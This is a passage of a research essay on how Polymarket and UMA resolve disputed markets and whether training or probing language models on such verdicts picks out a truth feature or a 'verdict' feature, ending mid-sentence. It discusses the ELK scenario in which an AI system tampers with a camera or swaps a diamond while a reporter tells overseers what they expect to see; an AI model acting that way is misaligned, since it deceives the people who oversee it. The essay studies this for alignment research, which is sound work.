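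In all 36 cases, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. This would happen even if the voters were honest, because somebody who studies a question and concludes that the answer is No has a reason both to buy No shares and to vote No. A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, who calls himself Scout, made a stronger version of this argument to the Journal. He admitted that he routinely bet on disputes in which he voted, and said that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. UMA.rocks had dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

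To determine whether voters were guided by research or self-interest, we would need cases in which a voter's bet and the evidence favored opposite outcomes. Neither analysis looked for such cases.

Hart Lambur, a founder of UMA, told Devor that the votes in question "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, the conflicts did no direct harm in those cases, but they could still have had an indirect effect, since a large holder can influence other voters by announcing a position, as may have happened in the Trump–Xi market. James Fry, a spokesman for the foundation behind UMA, said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

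Polymarket answered that penalties create "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", whatever bets a voter holds. But the penalty is only 0.1% of the stake. A holder with a million tokens, worth about $510,000, would lose $510 for voting with the minority, and a modest position on Polymarket could easily be worth more. If the false answer won, the voters who chose it would lose nothing, and those who voted for the true answer would be penalized instead.

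A better defence is that anyone who corrupted the vote would damage the value of their own tokens. Whether this is enough depends on how much there is to gain. Liu and colleagues compared the stake needed to control the vote with the potential profit from a false ruling, which they estimated from the money at stake in each market at the time of the dispute. They found that the potential profit was larger in 24 of 3,029 disputed markets. They probably overestimated what an attacker could collect, because other people would own some of the winning shares. They may also have overestimated the stake needed, since an attacker who looks likely to win can expect other voters to join in to avoid the penalty.

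### The Ukraine mineral deal

The best-known suspected attack involved a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. The two governments had nearly signed in late February, but the ceremony fell through after Trump and Zelenskyy quarrelled on camera at the White House. The market's trading volume was about $7 million.

In late March, days before the deadline and with no deal in place, someone proposed resolving the market to Yes. Someone else challenged the proposal, which sent the question to a vote of UMA token holders. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, a large holder of UMA tokens cast a substantial number of votes for Yes, and Yes won. Holders of No shares got nothing. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against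 the expectations of our users" but refused to compensate them, although it had refunded traders after the ruling on Barron Trump's cryptocurrency a year earlier.

Liu and colleagues think the correct answer at that point was "too early", since nobody could yet know whether there would be a deal by the end of the month. The dispute was about whether a qualifying agreement existed, and the deal people had been discussing was still unsigned and under negotiation. Someone could argue that Ukraine had in effect agreed in February, when officials said the terms were settled. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April.

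The payoff calculation suggests how one large holder might carry a vote without owning 65% of the stake. Voters who expect a large block to go to Yes, and doubt that enough others will vote against it, can avoid the penalty by voting Yes themselves. The voting record doesn't include voters' reasons, so it doesn't show how many did this and how many believed that Ukraine had agreed. Either way, a researcher who took the label from this market would mark "Ukraine agreed to a US mineral deal before April 2025" as true.

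### How often people dispute an answer

Polymarket and UMA both stress that disputes are rare. Published rates range from 0.2% to 1%, mainly because the counts cover different things and periods. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent count, which runs up to 1 September 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
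| Wen and colleagues | 558 disputed events | 140,582 events | 0.40% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.20% |
| Polymarket's statement to Devor | markets that went to a vote | all markets in the past 12 months | 0.21% |

Nechepurenko and Jia et al. both divide the number of disputes by the number of proposals, but the later dataset includes more of Polymarket's systems and a period of very fast growth. It has 13 times as many proposals but fewer than three times as many disputes. Much of the growth was presumably in routine markets, such as those on sports results, where there is seldom anything to dispute. Wen et al. counted each disputed event once, however many times it was disputed, so their count is lower than Nechepurenko's.

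Polymarket's 0.21% is close to the 0.20% of Jia and colleagues, but the similarity seems to be a coincidence, because one figure counts markets that went to a vote within a year and the other counts every dispute on record. According to Polymarket, a market that is disputed once and then settles on the second proposal never goes to a vote.

That account does not fit the number of votes. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA voting records from before June 2026. If each vote required two disputes, the 4,334 disputes that Jia and colleagues counted could have produced at most 2,167 votes. Some of the records may concern UMA's other customers, but a simpler explanation, based on OpenZeppelin's description, is that first disputes also go to the voters even though the market does not wait for the result.

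In 1,792 of the 3,323 records (54%), the voters chose "too early". They chose Yes in 823, No in 640 and unknown in 68. So most votes did not establish what had happened, and the people who proposed answers in those cases may simply have been in a hurry. Liu and colleagues regard the "too early" disputes as harmless. Of the 1,531 votes with another result, 4.4% ended in unknown, the closest thing UMA has to an annulment.

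A dispute rate of 0.2% does not imply an accuracy of 99.8%. Some disputed answers are right, as in the NASCAR case. Undisputed errors are more worrying for anyone who wants labels, because these counts don't include them.

Disputing an answer is also a gamble. Polymarket's older documentation gives a proposer who wins a dispute half of the disputer's bond. If a successful disputer receives the same amount, the prize is $375 and the risk is $750. For someone with no shares in the market, a dispute is worthwhile only if the chance of winning, q, satisfies

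q × 375 > (1 − q) × 750

which means that q must be above two-thirds. Someone who holds a lot of shares has a much stronger reason to dispute, but a false answer in a small market can become final because nobody looked at it within two hours, or because the only person who noticed thought that the odds of winning were no better than even. And a disputer who expects the voters to side with the proposer has no reason to object, however clear the facts are.

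A dispute rate measures how often someone expected to profit from a challenge. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of verdicts, including undisputed ones, against the evidence, as an expert did for Bosse and colleagues.

### Language models that agree with the rulings

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce UMA's decisions. They gave five models web search and the criteria for 259 disputed markets that had since resolved, and told them to use only information from before each ruling. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted.

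DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the final resolution on 232 markets, or 89.58%. The agreement rate was 89.19% for Qwen-Max, 88.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78.38% for GPT-4o, and 71.43% for a version of GPT-4o designed for search. Qwen-Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the markets. Wen and colleagues conclude that the best models could help settle disputes but not replace the voters.

Some of these resolutions may not have come from voters. The sample includes any market disputed at least once, and Wen and colleagues give "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved" as a typical history. In that sequence, nobody challenged the second proposal, so the market resolved without a vote. Such markets are probably easier than those disputed twice, and the figure of 89.58% combines the two.

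The models may also have had help from the market price, which by the time of a ruling often shows which answer traders expect, and from voters' public arguments. The instructions limited the models to information from before the ruling, but this would include both. A model that found a page showing Yes at 95 cents could match the ruling without judging the evidence. Newer models might score higher, but for the same reason a higher score would not settle whether they were judging the facts or predicting the vote.

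Wen and colleagues, like Kota, count the recorded verdict as the correct answer, and they report no independent check of the 27 markets on which DeepSeek disagreed. If the mineral deal was among the 259, a model that answered No or "too early" would have been marked wrong.

### Traders who forecast the ruling

Some traders now bet on how a question will be resolved instead of trying to predict the event. In July 2025, during the argument about Zelenskyy's suit, CoinDesk interviewed a trader who calls himself RememberAmalek, who had made $300,000 by finding flaws in the polls and predicting that Zohran Mamdani would win New York's mayoral primary. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reports that he openly admitted betting on UMA's resolutions rather than on the underlying facts. This is the reporter's paraphrase of one trader's account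 of his own strategy.

He said this can work because UMA penalises the losing side, so voters back the answer they expect to win, whether or not the facts support it. He also complained that one person with millions of tokens could decide markets worth millions of dollars. He preferred that Polymarket settle disputes itself, professionally and transparently.

It is rational to bet on the ruling rather than the facts whenever the two might differ. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that an event happened but thinks there is only a 40% chance that the voters will rule Yes. A Yes share is then worth 40 cents to them, and buying it at 60 cents would be a mistake. To profit, the trader has to know how the large holders read similar questions, what Polymarket is likely to clarify, and which answer the other voters expect to win.

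On most markets, such as those on football matches, this makes no difference because the ruling is all but certain to follow the facts. But when a dispute is likely, a trader who knows only the facts will tend to lose money to one who also understands the voters, and the price will move towards the second trader's forecast. In *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World*, the blogger reticulating points out that traders bet on the criteria as they stand, while voters also see every clarification Polymarket adds later. To forecast the ruling, a trader must therefore sometimes predict clarifications that Polymarket has not yet written.

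## Three things a model might represent: the truth, current belief and the coming verdict

Some traders forecast the ruling instead of the event. A language model learns from text about both, along with a lot of ordinary opinion. Its activations might therefore contain separate features for what will happen, what people currently think and how the resolver will rule, each of which would look like an answer to the same question.

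### One telephone call

An earlier invented question asked whether two heads of government would speak by telephone before 1 July. Suppose memoirs and archives show that these governments nearly always talk in a crisis like the present one, so a call is 90% likely, but that they announce only one call in ten. Few people have put this evidence together. On 20 June, most people who follow the subject, including the person who will resolve the question, think the chance of a call is about 50%. The resolver will rule Yes if a credible source reports a call, and No otherwise.

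If nobody reports a call that didn't happen, the chance of a Yes ruling is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that had learned all of this, and had a feature for each quantity, would give these readings on 20 June:

| Feature | What it tracks | "They will speak" | "They will not speak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature | whether the statement is true in the world | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Current-belief feature | what people, resolvers included, believe now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
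| Verdict feature | what the resolver will conclude after seeing the evidence | 0.09 | 0.91 |

A truth feature gives only an estimate, because the model has no information from the future, and the estimate will be poor if the model's information is poor. The current-belief feature covers beliefs only up to 20 June. The verdict feature covers what the resolver concludes in July, once the evidence is in. Where token holders vote, the resolver's conclusion is the result of the vote, even if some voters privately disagree.

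The example depends on the features giving probabilities. If each gave only a Yes or a No, at least two of the three would agree on any question. Even with probabilities, one question can't identify a feature, because a reading may be right by luck. A verdict feature has to match the rulings across many questions, including those where the ruling and the event differ.

### Why consistency does not pick one out

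Each row of the table adds up to 1, so all three features meet the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its denial sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search also penalises hedging. On this question its total penalty is 0.01 for the truth feature, 0.0081 for the verdict feature and 0.25 for the current-belief feature. The verdict feature has the lowest penalty only because its probabilities are furthest from 0.5.

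If there is a 4% chance that the resolver will annul the question instead of ruling No, the verdict feature is 0.09 for Yes and 0.87 for No. These add up to 0.96 instead of 1, so the feature's penalty rises to 0.0097, which is still just below the truth feature's.

Stricter logical tests can also fail to distinguish the truth feature from the verdict feature. For example, the chance that the leaders speak must equal the chance that they speak and announce it plus the chance that they speak in secret. The truth feature passes, since 0.90 = 0.09 + 0.81. The verdict feature also passes, since 0.09 = 0.09 + 0. Its value for a secret call is 0 because a resolver who relies on public reports will never rule that one took place. The rulings are consistent with each other because the resolver treats unreported calls as if they never happened.

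Real resolvers are not always consistent. Polymarket treated late evidence differently in the Strategy market and the strike market. A test that combined many questions might detect a verdict feature that reproduced such inconsistencies, but it would not detect one that tracked a consistently wrong resolver.

### Burns's short list

Collin Burns, lead author of the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, argued in 2022 that a very capable model would have only a few truth-like features, and that researchers could tell them apart.

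Burns first argued that a model has a reason to represent truth because true text tends to be followed by more true text, so estimating whether the text so far is true helps the model predict the next word. He then imagined a prompt that lists very hard questions with correct answers that no human could check. A good predictor that could work out such answers ought to continue with more correct ones, which would require it to represent whether an answer is correct. He put the chance that something like this would hold, by default or after an easy modification, at roughly 75–80%.

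Burns also thought the list of rivals would be short. On an ordinary question, it may help the model to represent whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it true, but it would rarely help to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asked. A researcher could therefore search for one feature that satisfies the consistency conditions, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on until the list was complete. He expected between two and eight candidates to remain, and thought even about a thousand would be manageable.

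If only two features remained, one for human opinion and one for the model's own view, a researcher could separate them using questions too hard for people. The human-opinion feature should read about 50% on these questions, because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own view should read close to 0% or 100%. Burns meant this to apply to future models, and guessed that the models of 2022 might have only a feature for roughly what a human would say is true.

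On the telephone question, Burns's test rejects the current-belief feature, which reads 0.50, as he intended, and keeps the truth feature, which reads 0.90. But it also keeps the verdict feature, which is just as confident in the opposite answer.

Burns's list did not include a verdict feature, though his argument gives some reason to expect one. One of his examples of a future model was trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. Reporters, like resolvers, work from the evidence that reaches them. To do this task well, a model would have to predict what reporters will conclude as well as what will happen, and the two could differ whenever relevant facts stayed hidden.

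### Objections to the short list

One reader of Burns's argument pointed out that a feature for human opinion could be confident and wrong, for instance when people have been deceived but think they have all the relevant information. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people have no real opinion, and the reader accepted that this might work. Forecasting questions seem well suited to this approach, because people are often unsure before the event. But it does not help against a feature for the coming verdict, because a resolver who has no opinion before the event will form one afterward.

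Others doubted that the list would be short. Language models are good at playing characters, so a model might represent how people of many political and religious outlooks would answer, and those outlooks overlap in complicated ways. One critic gave a more mathematical version. If a model stores each of 300 unrelated facts along its own direction in the activations, one can combine these directions into a probe that labels any chosen set of the 300 statements true and the rest false, and gives each statement's negation the opposite label. There are 2³⁰⁰ such probes, and only one labels every statement correctly.

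A defender of Burns answered that a model with a limited number of parameters can compute only a limited number of useful things. I think both sides can be right, because the model may regularly use only a few truth-like features even though a huge number of directions would pass a consistency test. For a researcher running a search, the number of directions that pass is more worrying, unless the features the model uses are also the most prominent.

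A reader also objected that the argument depends on how simply a model represents truth. If a simple probe can read it, honest answers are easier to extract than answers calculated to look true. But then a probe trained with labels should also find the truth, so doing without labels is less of an advantage. The reader thought honest answers would more likely than not be simpler, at least until models were somewhat past human ability.

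The original experiments could not settle these questions. Burns and colleagues scored their probe against correct answers to questions that people can answer, such as whether a review is favourable, so a feature for human opinion would also have scored well. Burns himself said the paper did not show that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

### A translator and a simulator

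A year earlier, Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center had described a very similar choice in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after a given series of actions, and its designers choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video accurately, the system must in some sense take the tampering into account, but people watching it will see a safe diamond.

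The designers therefore add a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training.

The direct translator converts the system's internal account of what happened into human terms. If the system tracks what is at every position in the room, the translator checks those positions for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses little of that account. It predicts what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, and reports that. If the diamond is gone but a tampered video still shows it in the vault, the translator answers No and the simulator answers Yes.

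Like the truth feature, the direct translator can be only as accurate as the model's own information, so even a perfect translator will repeat the model's mistakes.

The human simulator resembles the verdict feature more than the current-belief feature, because it reports what somebody would believe after seeing the evidence. In the vault example, the system predicts the video and the simulator predicts a person's judgment of it. A current-belief feature is closer to the judgment of somebody who has not yet seen the video. To predict the verdict on a forecasting question, the model would have to predict what evidence will reach the resolver and how the resolver will apply the criteria.

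The likeness isn't perfect, because a simulator copies one person's reasoning, while a verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the evidence, such as a clarification from Polymarket or how a large token holder plans to vote. A feature that simulated only an honest, careful judge would therefore miss some verdicts.

Burns's confidence test would not remove a human simulator of this kind, because a person who sees a clear video of a diamond is confident that the diamond is there. Even when people are unsure, a reporter's confidence doesn't prove that it knows more than they do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a related idea, rewarding reporters whose answers are more variable, and gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick a situation consistent with what people can see, and describe it as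 real. Its answers would be more definite than a person's but would contain no extra knowledge.

Resolved forecasts would help expose that trick. A reporter that picks at random on questions where people's information leaves the answer at 50% will be right about half the time, which would become obvious after enough questions.

### Experiments with a barista and with Bob

Experiments have shown that a model can represent a fact and somebody's mistaken belief about it at the same time. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. They paired each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and ran the text through Mistral-7B, a small model. They trained one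 set of probes to read whether the statement was true in the story and another to read whether the main character believed it.

Probes could read the truth accurately from many parts of the network. Most parts did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle stages exceeded 80% accuracy. In some places a single probe could read both at once.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the features affected the model's answers. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised Mistral's score on stories with a mistaken character from 33% to 66%, but lowered its score on the other stories from 95% to 85%. So the representations seem to play some part in the model's reasoning, though the adjustment was crude.

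*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* applied similar probes to models that process images and video, and again found the character's belief represented in many parts of the network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reading of the facts stays fairly stable when researchers reword the prompt, while the reading of other people's beliefs changes even when the rewording should make no difference. If a verdict feature is also sensitive to wording, it may be harder to pin down than a truth feature.

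Noor's belief is easy to infer because the story states what she saw. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models that give wrong answers themselves. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the correct total with the first digit raised by one, so he would mark 21 + 34 = 65 as true.

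In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to hard questions with Bob in it. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every true statement above every false one. The best probe, which used labels, scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe therefore recovered about three-quarters of the difference between the other two scores, even though the models' own answers in Bob's prompts were wrong.

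This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a truth feature behind unreliable answers, with two reservations. Probes at later stages of the network sometimes followed the model's wrong output instead of the truth. The label-free methods also did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the data, as its inventors intended. However, it rarely switched to tracking the output.

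Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise such probes more generally. Across 16 models, they found that common probing methods did not give a reliable truth direction that carried over to new data, and that some did worse than asking the model directly. They also found that true and false were not mirror images in the activations, which challenges a basic assumption of contrast-consistent search, and that the models had a further signal for statements that were neither.

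### Truth or common opinion?

In the barista story and the addition task, the researchers knew the truth. Outside such settings, a probe that seems to track truth may be tracking what most people accept. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that its probes probably capture the overlap between the two, since models learn largely by imitating human text. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes may instead capture the model's own belief. In its experiments, probe readings helped predict when a model would take back an answer, but were less reliable for judging whether the answer was right.

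The most direct recent test used outdated beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) chose 15 historical characters, ten real people such as Charles Darwin and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared 120 false statements that people of the time believed, for instance that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with 120 false statements on similar topics that people of the time would have rejected. If a truth probe's scores partly reflected whether a statement was once widely believed, the outdated beliefs should score higher.

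The two groups scored almost the same. The researchers also looked for the direction that best separated them, which amounts to a feature for "people of that era would agree". In Llama 3.3 70B, its cosine with the truth direction was −0.003, meaning the two directions were nearly at right angles. The model could therefore represent who would endorse a statement separately from whether the statement was true.

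The result rules out a truth probe that follows the opinions of 1882, but a probe that had picked up a feature for present-day opinion would have passed just as easily. Sturgeon and colleagues counted a statement as false if modern consensus rejects it, and the probe was trained on ordinary true and false statements that people had labeled in much the same way.

Further training can also change a truth probe's scores. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, training Llama to play a historical character raised the scores of that era's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training it on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave much more widely, raised the scores of false statements such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28.

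*Social Priors* (2026) gives a sharper example. It trained copies of one model on texts describing rival versions of the world, then read every copy with a single truth direction, found beforehand in the original model using statements about cities and translations. Negating a claim that a copy had learned made it read as less true, while negating a claim from a rival world made it read as more true. This held in all 12 testable cases. The rival accounts cannot all be correct, so the direction was tracking what each copy had learned to accept, whether or not it was true.

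Some experiments avoid the problem by design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) asks whether probes can recover a model's usual answer while the model plays a character who denies it. The paper asked the model each question five times and discarded those the model usually got wrong. That makes sense for a study of lying, but it removes every question that could show whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's mistaken belief.

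Forecasting questions can at least separate truth from common opinion, because events sometimes surprise people.

### No experiment has isolated a verdict feature

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have isolated a verdict feature. In the nearest ones, Noor's belief follows from the story so far, Bob's mistakes follow a fixed rule, and Darwin's opinions were on record long before anyone trained a model. A verdict on a forecasting question, by contrast, comes later and depends on evidence that nobody has yet seen.

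Language models have reproduced most resolutions of disputed Polymarket markets, but this doesn't show whether they internally represent the truth, current belief or the coming verdict, because the researchers compared the models' written answers, not their activations.

This isn't strong evidence against verdict features, because experimenters have mostly tested statements for which a resolver's verdict would match the truth. A model might also work out how a resolver would rule only when something in the prompt makes it relevant, much as Burns supposed about the opinions of Bill Gates. If so, a researcher who gave the model only the statement "They will speak before 1 July" might never find a verdict feature. Adding the resolution criteria, which often name the sources and sometimes the resolver, would make one more likely to appear.

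Researchers could adapt Zhu and colleagues' method to look for a representation of the coming verdict. The stories would describe an event and a tribunal that accepts only what an official gazette prints, and would stop before the tribunal ruled. In some, the event would happen but the gazette would be sure to leave it out. In others, the gazette would be about to print a false report. Researchers could then train one probe on the event and another on the coming ruling, and check whether the two give different readings in stories not used for training. If they did, this would show that a model can represent a coming verdict separately from the facts. The same probes would still need to be tested on real questions, where the model also has to estimate whether the event will happen at all.

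## Whether recorded outcomes favour the verdict feature over the truth feature

Suppose the experiment with the gazette succeeded, and a researcher now has both a truth feature and a verdict feature from the same model. The forecasting proposal would choose between them by running resolved questions through the model and keeping the feature that matches more of the recorded answers. There is a simple argument that this would pick the verdict feature:

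1. The model represents both the truth and the coming verdict.
2. The labels are verdicts.
3. Some verdicts are wrong.
4. The verdict feature predicts some of the wrong verdicts.
5. Choosing the feature that fits the labels best therefore favours the verdict feature.

We can be fairly confident that the labels are verdicts and that some are wrong. There is much less evidence on whether models have verdict features, or whether anything could predict the wrong verdicts in advance.

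### An invented example with 2,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 2,000 resolved questions. On 200 of them, the judges had expected the opposite verdict while the question was open. On 20, the verdict was wrong about the event. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the truth feature is right about every event and the verdict feature is right about every ruling, although no real feature could be.

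The current-belief feature misses 200 labels, the truth feature misses 20 and the verdict feature misses none. The surprising outcomes therefore rule out the current-belief feature, as the proposal intends, but not the verdict feature, which is right about surprising rulings too. The verdict feature matches the label on all 20 questions where it and the truth feature disagree. If each label were equally likely to match either feature, the chance of this would be about one in a million, so the researcher would probably treat the choice as settled.

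The researcher might try to clean the data by dropping every question with a disputed answer. If this removes 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts, the truth feature still misses 8 labels and the verdict feature misses none. A result of 8 out of 8 would happen by chance once in 256 times, so most researchers would still find it convincing.

A less perfect verdict feature also makes mistakes of its own. Let w be the number of wrong verdicts, a the number of those that the verdict feature predicts, and b the number of right verdicts that it misses. The truth feature misses w labels. The verdict feature misses

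(w − a) + b

so it fits better only if a is greater than b. The wrong verdicts it predicts must outnumber the right verdicts it misses.

| Case | Wrong verdicts | Of these, predicted (a) | Right verdicts missed (b) | Labels the verdict feature misses | Labels the truth feature misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal verdict feature, all questions | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ideal verdict feature, disputed questions dropped | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
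| Imperfect verdict feature, all questions | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Imperfect verdict feature, disputed questions dropped | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In the last case, recorded outcomes favour the truth feature. Dropping disputed questions can therefore change which feature the outcomes favour when the verdict feature is imperfect, but not when it is ideal.

A real truth feature would also misjudge many events, because it can only estimate what will happen. If both features misjudge the same 300 events, each misses roughly 300 more labels and the gap between them hardly changes. But two features from a real model might also disagree for reasons unrelated to the resolver. If they disagreed on 100 other questions, with the label equally likely to match either, chance would typically move the gap by about 10 labels in either direction. A lead of 8 for the verdict feature could easily disappear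 or reverse.

### Whether the model has both features

The argument is weakest at its first step, since no published experiment appears to have isolated a verdict feature. If the candidates don't include one, the labels cannot be used to select it, and the truth feature may be selected only because the other candidates are worse.

However, a candidate can cause the problem without representing the resolver in any detail. A feature for "newspapers will report this" would also be low for the secret telephone call between two heads of government. It would agree with many of the same wrong verdicts, and it would be obviously useful to a model trained on a lot of news.

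Training a model on resolved questions could also create or strengthen a verdict feature. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news and make forecasts, rewarding each forecast by its Brier score against the eventual outcome. They point out that under such a score, the best forecast a model can make from what it has read is the true probability of the outcome that will be scored. If that outcome is a verdict, the best forecast is the probability of the verdict.

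On the telephone question, the chance of a call was 90% and the chance of a Yes ruling was 9%. A forecaster who said 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.74, compared with 0.08 for one who said 9%. A model trained on many such questions would learn to forecast rulings. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, training raised accuracy on later Polymarket questions from 41.6% to 50.5%, but better forecasts of events could account for the entire gain.

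A model may have a verdict feature but no truth feature. In that case better labels would not help, because there would be no truth feature for them to select.

### What researchers use as labels

Researchers who train or score models on resolved questions nearly always use a verdict as the label, though the resolver varies. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the training questions for AlphaBet, uses verdicts from Polymarket's resolution process. The researchers collected 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and applied four filters, which required an event to stay open for more than a week, trade steadily, leave some real uncertainty and have enough news coverage. None of the filters tests whether the verdict was right.

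Each event in the collection produces about four forecasts, made on different dates and scored against the same outcome. One wrong verdict therefore trains the model in the same wrong direction about four times.

All 12 models that Ye and colleagues tested on this collection did worse than the market's prices. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market. These scores add up the errors over all the options, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. Since a price is a forecast of the ruling, part of the market's lead could come from traders' knowledge of how Polymarket resolves questions. That part is probably small, because few markets end in a dispute.

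*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a dataset that labels an answer correct if its final Polymarket price was 99 cents or more. This rule excludes markets that paid both sides equally, but it keeps wrongly resolved ones, because the price of the declared winner still goes to a dollar. For the Strategy contract for May, the rule would record that the company had not sold any bitcoin.

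Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, scored groups of AI agents on 100 resolved Polymarket questions. They describe Polymarket's resolutions as independent of any judge, curator or evaluator. The resolutions were independent of the experimenters, who did not grade the answers, but people propose answers on Polymarket and token holders decide the disputes.

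Other projects resolve questions with a language model or a news article instead of a platform. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resolve 5,620 questions and discarded those it could not resolve with high confidence. They do not report how often it was wrong. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an earlier paper from the same group (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls the outcomes of prediction-market questions "very noisy". This seems to refer mostly to chance in the events themselves, not to mistaken rulings.

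The answers used for OpenForecaster came directly from news articles. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had one model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, usually because the article did not clearly support the answer, and further filtering left 52,183. As a check, a third model was given each remaining question with its source article, and it produced the expected answer 95% of the time. This shows that most labels agree with their articles, but a wrong label taken from a mistaken article would also pass.

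Chandak and colleagues were stricter with their test questions, keeping only the 85% that another model could answer correctly using web search and then reviewing the rest by hand. This removes labels that other sources contradict, but it doesn't catch mistakes that other sources repeat.

Market prices can also serve as labels before a question resolves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used Polymarket prices as a stand-in for the true probability. Such labels reflect traders' current beliefs, so choosing the feature that best fits them would favour the current-belief feature, and surprising events could not count against it.

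The audit by Bosse and colleagues appears to be the only one of these projects in which a person resolved a random sample of questions again and reported how often the recorded answer was wrong. Of the 100 answers checked, 2 were the wrong way round, which is the best evidence that errors occur often enough that they could matter.

### Whether wrong verdicts are too rare to matter

The choice between the two candidates depends on the questions where they disagree, and in the invented example all 20 of those labels are wrong. The low overall error rate of 1% doesn't help with this choice, although it is very good by the standards of machine learning, where researchers often get useful models from much worse labels.

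Because wrong verdicts are rare, the verdict feature's advantage is fragile. With only 20 errors to predict, it does worse than the truth feature if it mispredicts more than 20 of the 1,980 right verdicts, or about 1%, and a real verdict feature might well do that. A small set may also contain no wrong verdicts, in which case two otherwise equal features would tie. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, a set of 200 questions has a 13% chance of containing none.

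Removing easy questions can raise the share of wrong verdicts. Forecast-Dojo excludes events if market prices already made the recorded outcome nearly certain. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 invented questions were like that, and the verdict was right on all of them. Removing them would leave 20 wrong verdicts among 1,000 questions, or 2%, up from 1%. The requirement for enough news coverage probably lowers the share, since wrong verdicts are more likely on events that few people report.

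Picking a feature that agrees with the truth 99% of the time would hardly matter on ordinary forecasting questions, which supply the labels. But the researcher wants a feature to use on questions that people cannot check, such as whether a diamond is still in the vault when the camera may have been tampered with. On those questions, what a resolver would conclude could differ from what is true much more often than 1% of the time.

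### Random errors and predictable errors

Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes only "introduce noise", because the resolver never sees the forecasts it will be used to score. This separation prevents the model from influencing its own reward, but it doesn't make the mistakes random, because a resolver can still make the same kind of mistake on the same kind of question.

Suppose a clerk enters the opposite answer on 20 of the 2,000 questions, chosen at random. Nothing distinguishes those questions in advance, so a verdict feature can do no better than give the same answers as the truth feature. Both then miss 20 labels, and the errors favour neither. If the verdict feature instead gave the opposite answer on 20 questions, on average only 0.2 of those would be among the clerk's 20, and it would miss 19.8 labels that it would otherwise have matched.

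A resolver might instead accept only public reports when judging 20 questions about secret meetings that really took place. A model that has learned that the governments involved keep such meetings quiet can predict No on all 20. The number of wrong verdicts is the same as before, but the verdict feature matches all of them.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose a truth feature gives a statement the probability t, a verdict feature gives a Yes ruling the probability r, and both are well judged. The gap between t and r cannot be larger than the chance that the verdict is wrong, because only wrong verdicts can make them differ. If that chance is 5%, t and r are at most five percentage points apart.

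When the researcher scores readings with the Brier score, the truth feature's average disadvantage on a question is

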